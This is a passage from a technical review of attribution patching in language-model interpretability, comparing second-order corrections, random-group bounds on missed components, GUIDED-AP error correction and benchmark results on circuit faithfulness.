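Zhang and Wang suggest scoring every component and applying the second-order correction only to those with a high R. On GPT-2, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the gain from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation. Each uncorrected component's second-order term is smaller than the threshold times its score, so if the uncorrected scores add up to 5 in absolute size, a threshold of 0.1 leaves out at most 0.5 in total. Higher-order terms can still add to the error.

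A threshold of 0.3 saved more work but kept much less of the gain.

| Model | Flagged | Cut in median error, flagged only | Cut in median error, all heads corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 7% | 10% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15% | 24% | 90% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19% | 30% | 90% |

The median understates the improvement, because correcting the worst 7% of scores barely changes it, even if the correction removes most of the total error. The 7% for Pythia-410M looks inconsistent with the 40% flagged at the same threshold in the earlier test. That test included neurons, probably patched before their activation function, where the median error is 35%. This test probably covered only heads, where the median error is 4%.

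The larger problem is that computing R requires δᵀHδ, which is all the one-step correction needs. Once researchers know R for every component, they can correct every score with no further model runs, so flagging saves no computation. Zhang and Wang estimate that selectively correcting the edges of GPT-2 Small takes 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for no correction and 5.8 for full correction. Their estimate adds 7% of the difference between full and no correction to the uncorrected time, so it omits the time needed to compute R for the other 93% of edges.

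Correcting only the components that R flags can save compute if the correction takes several steps. A five-step correction takes ten backward passes per component, while R takes two. If R flags 8% of the components, the average is 2 + 0.08 × 10 = 2.8 passes per component, or 28% of what correcting every component would take.

However, computing a separate Hessian-vector product for one component takes longer than measuring its exact effect (see "Does adding a second-order term fix the estimate?"). So although R explains why a score is wrong, measuring the exact effects is a faster way to find out which scores are wrong. A single product shared by all the components would take much less compute, but interactions between components would distort each value of R.

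### Bounding the effects of missed components

Kramár and colleagues offer a way to limit how large an effect could still be hidden among the unverified components. It relies on patching many of them at once:

1. Rank the components with AtP* and set aside the top K for verification. Kramár and colleagues use K = 1,024.
2. Draw a random group from the remaining components, including each with a small probability p.
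3. Patch the whole group in one run and record the change in the metric.
4. Repeat this many times with new groups.
5. For each component, compare the average change in runs that included it with the average in runs that didn't.

This works if effects are roughly additive, meaning that patching a group changes the metric by about the sum of its members' individual effects. Every other component is as likely to be in a group with the component of interest as in a group without it, so the other components' effects cancel on average. The difference between the two kinds of group then estimates the effect of the component of interest.

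Suppose 100,000 components remain, p is 0.01, and a researcher does 10,000 runs. Each run patches about 1,000 components, and each component is patched in about 100 runs. The results for one component might be as follows.

| | Runs | Average change in M | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component in the group | 100 | −0.35 | 0.20 |
| Component not in the group | 9,900 | −0.30 | 0.20 |

The estimated effect is −0.05, with a standard error of

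√(0.20²/100 + 0.20²/9,900) = 0.020.

A one-sided Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets of runs to have different variances, turns this into an upper limit. The usual null hypothesis is that an effect is zero. Here, it is that the effect is at least θ in size, because the aim is to rule out a large effect. The test statistic is

t = (θ − |difference|) / standard error.

At 99% confidence, t must be at least 2.36, so the smallest θ the test can rule out is 0.05 + 2.36 × 0.020, or about 0.10.

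The overall bound is the largest of these limits across all the remaining components. It needs no correction for running 100,000 tests. If some component has an effect of θ or more, its own test has at most a 1% chance of wrongly ruling that out, so the chance that every test rules out an effect that large is also at most 1%.

Taking the largest limit makes the bound loose. Even if none of the 100,000 components had any effect, the largest estimate would be about 4.5 standard errors by chance. The bound would then be (4.5 + 2.36) × 0.020, or about 0.14. Halving the bound takes four times as many runs. Still, 10,000 runs are a tenth of the number needed to measure every component, and they show which components have the largest estimates, so the researcher can verify those next.

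### When effects don't add up

Interactions between components bias the estimates. Kramár and colleagues work out the bias for a model in which each pair of components has an interaction σ, the extra change when both are patched. When component n is in the group, each other component m is there with probability p and adds σₙₘ. When n is not in the group, none of its interactions occur. The expected difference is therefore

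effect of n + p × (sum of n's interactions with all the others).

For example, suppose a component has an effect of −0.5 and its interactions add up to +10. With p = 0.03, the expected estimate is −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, which understates the effect by more than half. With p = 0.01, it is −0.4. A smaller p reduces the bias but includes each component in fewer runs. Kramár and colleagues tried 0.01 and 0.03 after finding that larger values consistently ranked components less well.

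More runs don't remove this bias, so a bound can be precise and still too low. The test also assumes the estimates are roughly normally distributed. The researchers found this mostly true on inspection, but suggested a bootstrap, which resamples the recorded runs, might be more reliable.

The bound applies to a component's individual signed effect, averaged over prompts, so it can't rule out redundant heads or components whose effects cancel across prompts.

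In one test by Kramár and colleagues, the method detected the largest false negative reasonably early. In another, where there was no large false negative, the bound kept falling as they added runs. The method saves the most computation over many prompts, because each run can use a different prompt pair. Verifying each of 1,024 components on each of 120 pairs takes 122,880 passes, but the number of random-group runs doesn't have to grow in proportion to the pairs.

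### Correcting the other scores on one prompt

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026) introduces GUIDED-AP, which uses exact measurements to estimate the errors of components that nobody has measured. On a single prompt, it corrects them all by the same amount. For an MLP layer with 14,336 neurons and a budget of 256 measurements, the steps are:

1. Sort the neurons by absolute score and divide them into eight equal groups.
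2. Measure eight neurons from each group, 64 in all, and calculate each one's error (exact effect minus score).
3. Use the other 192 measurements on the highest scores not yet measured.
4. Add the median of the 64 errors to every score that is still unmeasured.

The median suits this task because a few errors are much larger than the rest. If seven sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03 and the mean is 0.15. Adding 0.15 would make most of the scores less accurate. On the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-9B, replacing the median with the mean cut the benefit from 17% to 5%.

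The sample also has to include neurons with low scores. When the researchers used all 256 measurements on the highest-scoring neurons and shifted the scores by the median error among those neurons, the average error increased in eight of nine combinations of model and task. It nearly doubled on the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-9B.

The table shows how much GUIDED-AP reduced the average error compared with verifying the highest scores for the same running time.

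| Model | Indirect object | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17% | 18% | 14% |

In Gemma-2-9B, GUIDED-AP had the lower error for at least 96 of 100 prompt groups on every task. Whether it saves time depends on the accuracy required. On the indirect-object task, GUIDED-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer to get the error below 1%, compared with 16.4 for verification alone. On subject–verb agreement, verification alone reached that accuracy in 0.4 seconds, while GUIDED-AP took 1.25. On factual completion, GUIDED-AP stopped at an error of 1.2%, above the 1% target.

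It is unclear why thousands of neurons have errors in the same direction. One possible cause is a rounding error in the clean-run value, M(a), which would shift every exact effect equally because each one subtracts it. When the researchers recalculated the reference effects with a more precise final step, the gains in Gemma-2-9B fell to between 10% and 23%. The gains returned to about their original size when the sampled measurements also used the more precise step. Rounding in the final step therefore doesn't explain the shared error, but rounding elsewhere might, because the rest of the model still ran at ordinary precision.

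This correction does little to find missed components, so GUIDED-AP is more useful for estimating effect sizes than for finding the largest ones. The correction adds the same number to every unmeasured score, which leaves their order unchanged, apart from small differences when we rank by absolute value. A neuron with an effect of 0.5 and a score of zero still has about the same score as thousands of others. Verification alone already found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so these experiments couldn't show an improvement in recall.

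### Reusing errors across prompts

When many prompts share the same task, GUIDED-AP can estimate a separate error for each component. The researchers tested this on attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each task, they made 1,600 exact measurements across 50 calibration prompts, measuring the heads with the highest scores on each prompt. They used the results to correct average effects and to decide which heads to verify on new prompts.

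GUIDED-AP corrects the estimate of a head's average effect by adding the head's mean measured error to its average score. This requires no exact measurements on the new prompts. On factual completion, it cut the error of the averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5, although the measurements covered only 13% and 18% of the heads. The other heads kept their original scores, so an important head whose score was always low would still be missed.

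Estimating the average effects directly from the same 1,600 measurements gave 6 to 15 times more error than using the measurements to correct the attribution scores. The scores already include most of the variation between prompts, so a few measurements give more accurate results when used only to estimate the scores' errors.

A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. If scores are too low by 0.10 on average, adding 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but adding 0.25 leaves an error of 0.15. On the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5, the corrections raised the error of the averages by 52%.

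The researchers think selection bias may have caused this failure. Suppose a head's score is 0.4 too high on the one prompt in ten where it is large, and correct on the other nine. On average, the score is 0.04 too high. If the researchers measure the head only when its score is large, they will estimate that the score is 0.4 too high on average. Subtracting 0.4 from every score would then make the average 0.36 too low.

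In the same setting, a correction based on Hessian-vector products covered every head on every calibration prompt and lowered the error slightly, which fits the explanation. Measuring heads on randomly chosen prompts should avoid the bias, but the paper doesn't test this.

To decide which heads to verify, GUIDED-AP predicts the size of each head's error, ignoring the sign, from the head's current score and past errors. It ignores the sign because positive and negative errors can cancel in an average. If a head's error is +0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the rest, its average error is zero and no constant correction helps, but the head is worth verifying every time.

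With 16 checks per prompt over a projected 10,000 prompts, this choice had mixed results compared with verifying the highest scores for the same total compute. On the indirect-object task, it lowered the error by 12% in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5. On factual completion, it raised the error by 20% in Qwen3-8B and 18% in Qwen2.5, because the highest scores already included the largest errors.

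Calibration also takes many prompts to save as much compute as it uses. The researchers project that this takes about 500 to 2,700 prompts for correcting averages, where that helps at all. For learning which heads to verify, it takes 1,900 to 24,000 prompts with 16 checks per prompt, depending on the task and on whether the calibration uses exact measurements or Hessian-vector products. For 100 prompts, simply verifying the highest scores was the better use of compute in every setting.

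### Choosing a procedure

It makes sense to count the components first, because a small set can be measured in full. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so measuring all of them on 100 prompt pairs takes 14,400 forward passes, without missing any. Whole layers can be measured the same way. The other procedures become worthwhile for neurons, or for heads at separate token positions in a long prompt.

| Components and prompts | What the researcher needs | Procedure |
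|---|---|---|
| Whole layers, or heads in a small model | Every effect | Measure them all |
| Many small components, few prompts | The main contributors | Verify the highest scores |
| Many small components, any number of prompts | Evidence that nothing large is missing | Verify the highest scores, then patch random groups |
| Thousands of neurons, one prompt | Accurate effect sizes | GUIDED-AP's median shift |
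| Heads, thousands of prompts from one task | Accurate average effects | GUIDED-AP's correction for each component |

The table omits the reliability score because an exact measurement usually takes less compute than computing the score. The score is still useful to someone who already plans a multi-step correction, or who wants to know whether curvature explains an error found by verification.

How much a missed component matters depends on the claim. If a researcher wants a few neurons to study further, missing one does little harm. Kramár and colleagues suggest skipping the random-group test then, and say it can be reasonable to skip verification too if false positives don't matter. To claim that no other neuron has an effect above 0.1, a researcher needs the bound, and should repeat the test with a smaller p to see whether interactions are distorting it.

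Researchers can test corrections learned across prompts by setting aside some prompts, measuring the exact effects of ablating a random sample of heads on them, and checking whether the corrections reduce the error. This test would have exposed the failure in Qwen2.5 before anyone relied on the corrected averages.

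## Do more accurate scores find better circuits?

Researchers often score components in order to find a circuit, a set of components or connections that they say carries out a behaviour. They test the circuit by ablating everything outside it. Its faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives:

faithfulness = (M with only the circuit intact − M with everything ablated) ÷ (M for the whole model − M with everything ablated).

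A circuit with 1% of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges leaves out more than 32,000, and the test ablates all of those at once. Even an exact score gives only the effect of ablating a single edge.

### What single effects leave out

Suppose we ablate two components together. Their joint effect is

Δ₁ + Δ₂ + δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂ + higher-order interactions,

where H₁₂ contains the second derivatives that involve one entry from each component. Activation patching measures Δ₁ and Δ₂ exactly, but it never measures the interaction. The 32,000 ablated edges form more than 500 million pairs, so even small interactions can add up. Zhang and Wang leave these terms out of their second-order correction. They point out that the terms don't affect a ranking of components patched one at a time, and that the number of Hessian-vector products needed to measure them grows with the square of the number of components.

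Redundant components are the clearest case. Let M = x + y − xy + 0.1z, where x, y and z are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 after ablation. On the clean prompt, M = 1.1. Ablating x or y alone leaves M unchanged because the other is still 1, but ablating both lowers M by 1. Since δ₁ = δ₂ = −1 and H₁₂ = −1, the interaction term δ₁δ₂H₁₂ is −1, which accounts for the whole joint effect.

| Circuit | M | Faithfulness |
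|---|---|---|
| z | 0.1 | 9% |
| x | 1.0 | 91% |
| x and y | 1.0 | 91% |
| x and z | 1.1 | 100% |

A researcher who ranks components by their exact noising effects would choose z as the best single component. The gradient for x is 1 − y = 0, so the first-order score is correct and there is no error for a second-order correction to fix. Ranking by denoising effects would find x and y, which have effects of 1 each, but the researcher would then choose them as the best pair, even though x and z do better.

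*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that one-at-a-time interventions systematically miss redundant causes of this kind. It also points out that A can change B, and B can change the output, without A changing the output. A circuit that includes only components that affect the output can therefore omit the steps that build an important feature. In one circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a feature that promotes the next item had no incoming edges. When Mueller used that feature's activation as the metric instead of the output, the circuit included earlier features that detect single numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences, which more accurate scores for the original metric would not have found.

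### Recovering circuits that people had already found

Syed and colleagues tested edge attribution patching on three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out, which were indirect objects, greater-than and docstrings. They compared it with ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which measures the exact effect of patching each edge in the model and prunes those with little effect. They varied the cutoff to avoid fixing a circuit size, and computed the AUC for ranking the known circuit's edges above the rest. The gradient scores had the highest AUC on two tasks. ACDC did better on the third when it used KL divergence as its metric.

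The scores did this well despite agreeing only weakly with exact effects on the docstring task (R² = 0.27), because the AUC depends only on how the edges are ranked. Suppose a model has 100 edges. The five in the circuit have exact effects of 1, and the rest have effects of 0. If four of the five score 0.5, the fifth scores 10 and the rest score 0, all five rank above the others and the AUC is perfect. But R² is only 0.27, because of the one large overestimate. Something similar may have happened in the real data, where the outlying edges that Syed and colleagues examined were overestimates. On the indirect-object task, only six edges from outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

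ACDC also differs from ranking edges by their exact effects, because once it prunes one of two redundant edges, the other becomes essential. Its circuit may then work well but contain only one of the two. If the human reference lists both, the circuit can lose points even though the search made no mistake about the model.

The human references are imperfect too, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge. Hanna and colleagues found that overlap between circuits is a poor substitute for faithfulness unless it is very high or very low. The nodes in their circuits for naming a capital's country and naming a word's category had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

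Exact interventions can still improve a circuit found with gradient estimates. On the docstring task, pruning edges with attribution patching and then running ACDC on the rest recovered the known circuit better than attribution patching alone.

### Replacing the estimates with exact effects

Building circuits from exact effects, with everything else unchanged, is the most direct test of how much first-order error matters. Hanna and colleagues did this on the six tasks where they tested EAP-IG, which averages gradients over blended inputs. On the indirect-object task, exact effects had a large advantage with logit difference as the metric, but not with KL divergence. On gender bias, they had an advantage only in circuits of up to 500 edges. They were not clearly better on greater-than or capital cities, and they did worse than EAP-IG on word categories.

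Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison for the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). They measured the faithfulness of circuits with 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges and plotted it against circuit size. They used two measures. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. A circuit that doubles the model's preference for the right answer scores better on CPR but worse on CMD. For CPR, they selected the edges with the highest signed scores, which leaves out edges that work against the right answer. For CMD, they selected edges by the absolute value of their scores.

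CPR and CMD both depend mostly on large circuits. Random circuits score about 0.25 on CPR, which is the score the trapezoidal rule gives when faithfulness is 0 for every circuit with up to half the edges and 1 for the full model. The same rule gives the circuit with half the edges 40% of the total weight, and all the circuits with 1% of the edges or fewer less than 2% combined. If these small circuits all had zero faithfulness, they would add only about 0.015 to CMD. Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges, so the two sets of results are mostly about circuits of different sizes.

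The benchmark was also the basis of a 2025 competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from three teams. One team's "hybrid ensemble" averaged the scores from edge attribution patching, two versions of EAP-IG and a method that learns which edges to prune. The table shows CPR and then CMD for the three settings where researchers also measured exact effects. The second-order figures come from Zhang and Wang, who corrected each edge separately.

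| Source of the scores | GPT-2 Small, indirect object | Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| One gradient | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| Five second-order steps | 2.24 / 0.03 | 1.76 / 0.02 | 1.33 / 0.03 |
| Exact effects | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
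| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |

In GPT-2 Small, CPR rises steadily as the estimates get closer to the exact effects. First-order error is the best explanation for the gap between CPRs of 1.20 and 2.30, because the task, the ablation and the selection rule are the same for both.

The results for Qwen don't follow this pattern. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons why exact effects did badly there: the slow measurements limited them to fewer examples, and exact effects still treat each edge independently. The second-order results support the first reason. Five-step scores should be close to each edge's exact effect and also treat edges independently, but their CMD on the indirect-object task is 0.02, compared with 0.49 for exact effects. If the five-step scores are as accurate for this model's edges as they are for attention heads in a larger Qwen model,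 interactions can't explain the difference, and the small sample is the most likely cause.

GIM, the gradient method designed to capture joint effects, had a higher CPR than the five-step scores in both Qwen settings, so interactions may still matter. But part of its lead may come from getting the signs right.

The benchmark includes one model that its designers trained to contain a known circuit. On this model, one gradient distinguished the circuit's edges from the others with an AUC of 0.73, while exact effects scored 0.28, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A reversed sign would rank the circuit's edges below irrelevant ones, and correcting it would raise the score to 0.72. Redundancy could hide edges but would not by itself produce this ranking. Until the low score is explained, it is weak evidence against exact effects.

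### What the second-order correction adds

Zhang and Wang also checked whether their correction finds the right attention heads. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, ordinary attribution patching found 70.1% of the five heads with the largest exact effects. One second-order step raised this to 72.5%, ten-point integrated gradients to 73.0% and five second-order steps to 83.2%. Five steps therefore found about two thirds of a head more per prompt than ordinary attribution patching. For the top 20 heads, five steps raised the share only from 49.1% to 53.8%. In Pythia-410M, five steps raised the share of the top five heads found from 76.0% to 79.6%, a slightly smaller gain than from one step.

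These figures show that the correction brings the ranking closer to the exact one, but not that the heads form a faithful circuit. The benchmark tests faithfulness more directly. Five steps had a higher CPR and a lower CMD than one gradient and EAP-IG in five of the six settings Zhang and Wang tested. The exception was the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-2B, where EAP-IG had a higher CPR than five steps (3.29 against 2.15) and a single gradient had the lowest CMD (0.045, against 0.054 for each of the other two). A CPR above 3 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does, so EAP-IG's higher CPR doesn't make its circuits a better description of the model.

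### Changing the ablation or the selection rule

A mismatch between the ablation used for scoring and the one used for testing can matter much more than first-order error. Mueller and colleagues ran edge attribution patching with three kinds of replacement activation: counterfactual, mean, and "optimal", a fixed vector trained to do as little damage as possible. They always tested the circuits with counterfactual activations. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, CMD was 0.03 with counterfactual scores, 0.29 with mean scores and 0.30 with optimal ones. Replacing the single gradient with EAP-IG left CMD unchanged to two decimal places. A mismatch doesn't always hurt, though. On the same task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, mean scores did better than counterfactual ones, with a CPR of 0.71 compared with 0.26.

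Researchers also have to decide how to turn scores into a circuit. The simplest method is to keep the n highest-scoring edges, but the resulting circuit may have no complete path from input to output. A greedy search avoids this by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that connects to the circuit. Hanna and colleagues got more faithful circuits this way. Mueller and colleagues needed greedy search for only one of their methods, perhaps because their measures give little weight to small circuits, where missing paths matter most.

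Another team in the competition started with EAP-IG scores and mainly changed how it selected edges. It resampled the prompts and dropped edges whose scores changed sign between samples. It then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, filled the rest with the edges whose scores were largest in absolute value, and used integer programming instead of greedy search. CPR was higher than for EAP-IG in seven of nine settings, for example 2.39 against 2.08 on the indirect-object task in Llama-3.1-8B. CMD improved in three settings, worsened in three and stayed the same in three. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, it worsened from 0.14 to 0.45.

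The smaller differences may be noise. Arad and colleagues say all their results come from the private test set, but their figures for the older methods match the public-test results in *MIB*. For exact effects in GPT-2 Small, the public CPR was 2.30 and the private one 2.39, so the hybrid ensemble's 2.43 barely improves on the private score. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the measure.

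Edin and colleagues object to CMD as a measure because it penalizes methods for correctly finding components that oppose the right answer. These components have large absolute scores, so they enter the circuit early and lower its performance. The objection is fair for small circuits, but a circuit meant to explain the whole behaviour has to include these components eventually.

### Different prompts and different methods

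The circuit also depends on the counterfactual prompts, because they define the task. As Mueller and colleagues note, if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the circuit explains why the model prefers the right name to a random name, not why it produces the right name at all. Differences in counterfactuals can explain disagreements between studies, but not the gaps between the benchmark's methods, because the benchmark fixes the counterfactual for each prompt.

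*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examined how much circuits vary between prompts for the same task. It extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in six tasks and five models, keeping the top 10% of components. It then defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. With EAP-IG scores for attention heads and MLP layers, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit. For individual neurons, the median was 3.9%.

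High consistency was weak evidence of a good circuit. Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and layers lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. The circuits mostly shared the same MLP layers, which the model seems to need for everything. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks.

The choice of scoring method changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. Circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP, which replaces the gradient with a modified backward pass, had a Jaccard index of only 0.23 on the same task. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. First-order error may contribute to the disagreement between the methods, but RelP in this study also leaves out effects that pass through queries and keys. The study doesn't compare either method with exact effects, so it can't show which is more accurate.

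*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores components using the gradient of a task's loss with respect to the model's weights, instead of estimating ablation effects. It computes this gradient for 100 examples, averaging each over five paraphrases. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the variation in these gradients, separately for the attention heads in each layer and for the MLP weights. A head scores highly if it contributes a lot to those directions and the gradients in its layer point the same way across examples. The method requires no counterfactual prompts, although its loss still compares a right answer with a wrong one.

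In GPT-2 Small, the resulting rankings were about as good as those from edge attribution patching and EAP-IG, and sometimes better. On the indirect-object task, all of the top ten heads belonged to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found, as did EAP-IG's top ten. Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients did little better than chance. A score can therefore find important heads without approximating the effect of patching them.

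The test ablates the highest-scoring heads and measures how quickly performance falls, so it shows whether the model needs those heads, not whether they are enough on their own. In the redundant example, ablating both x and y would remove 91% of the model's performance, but keeping only x would preserve 91%.
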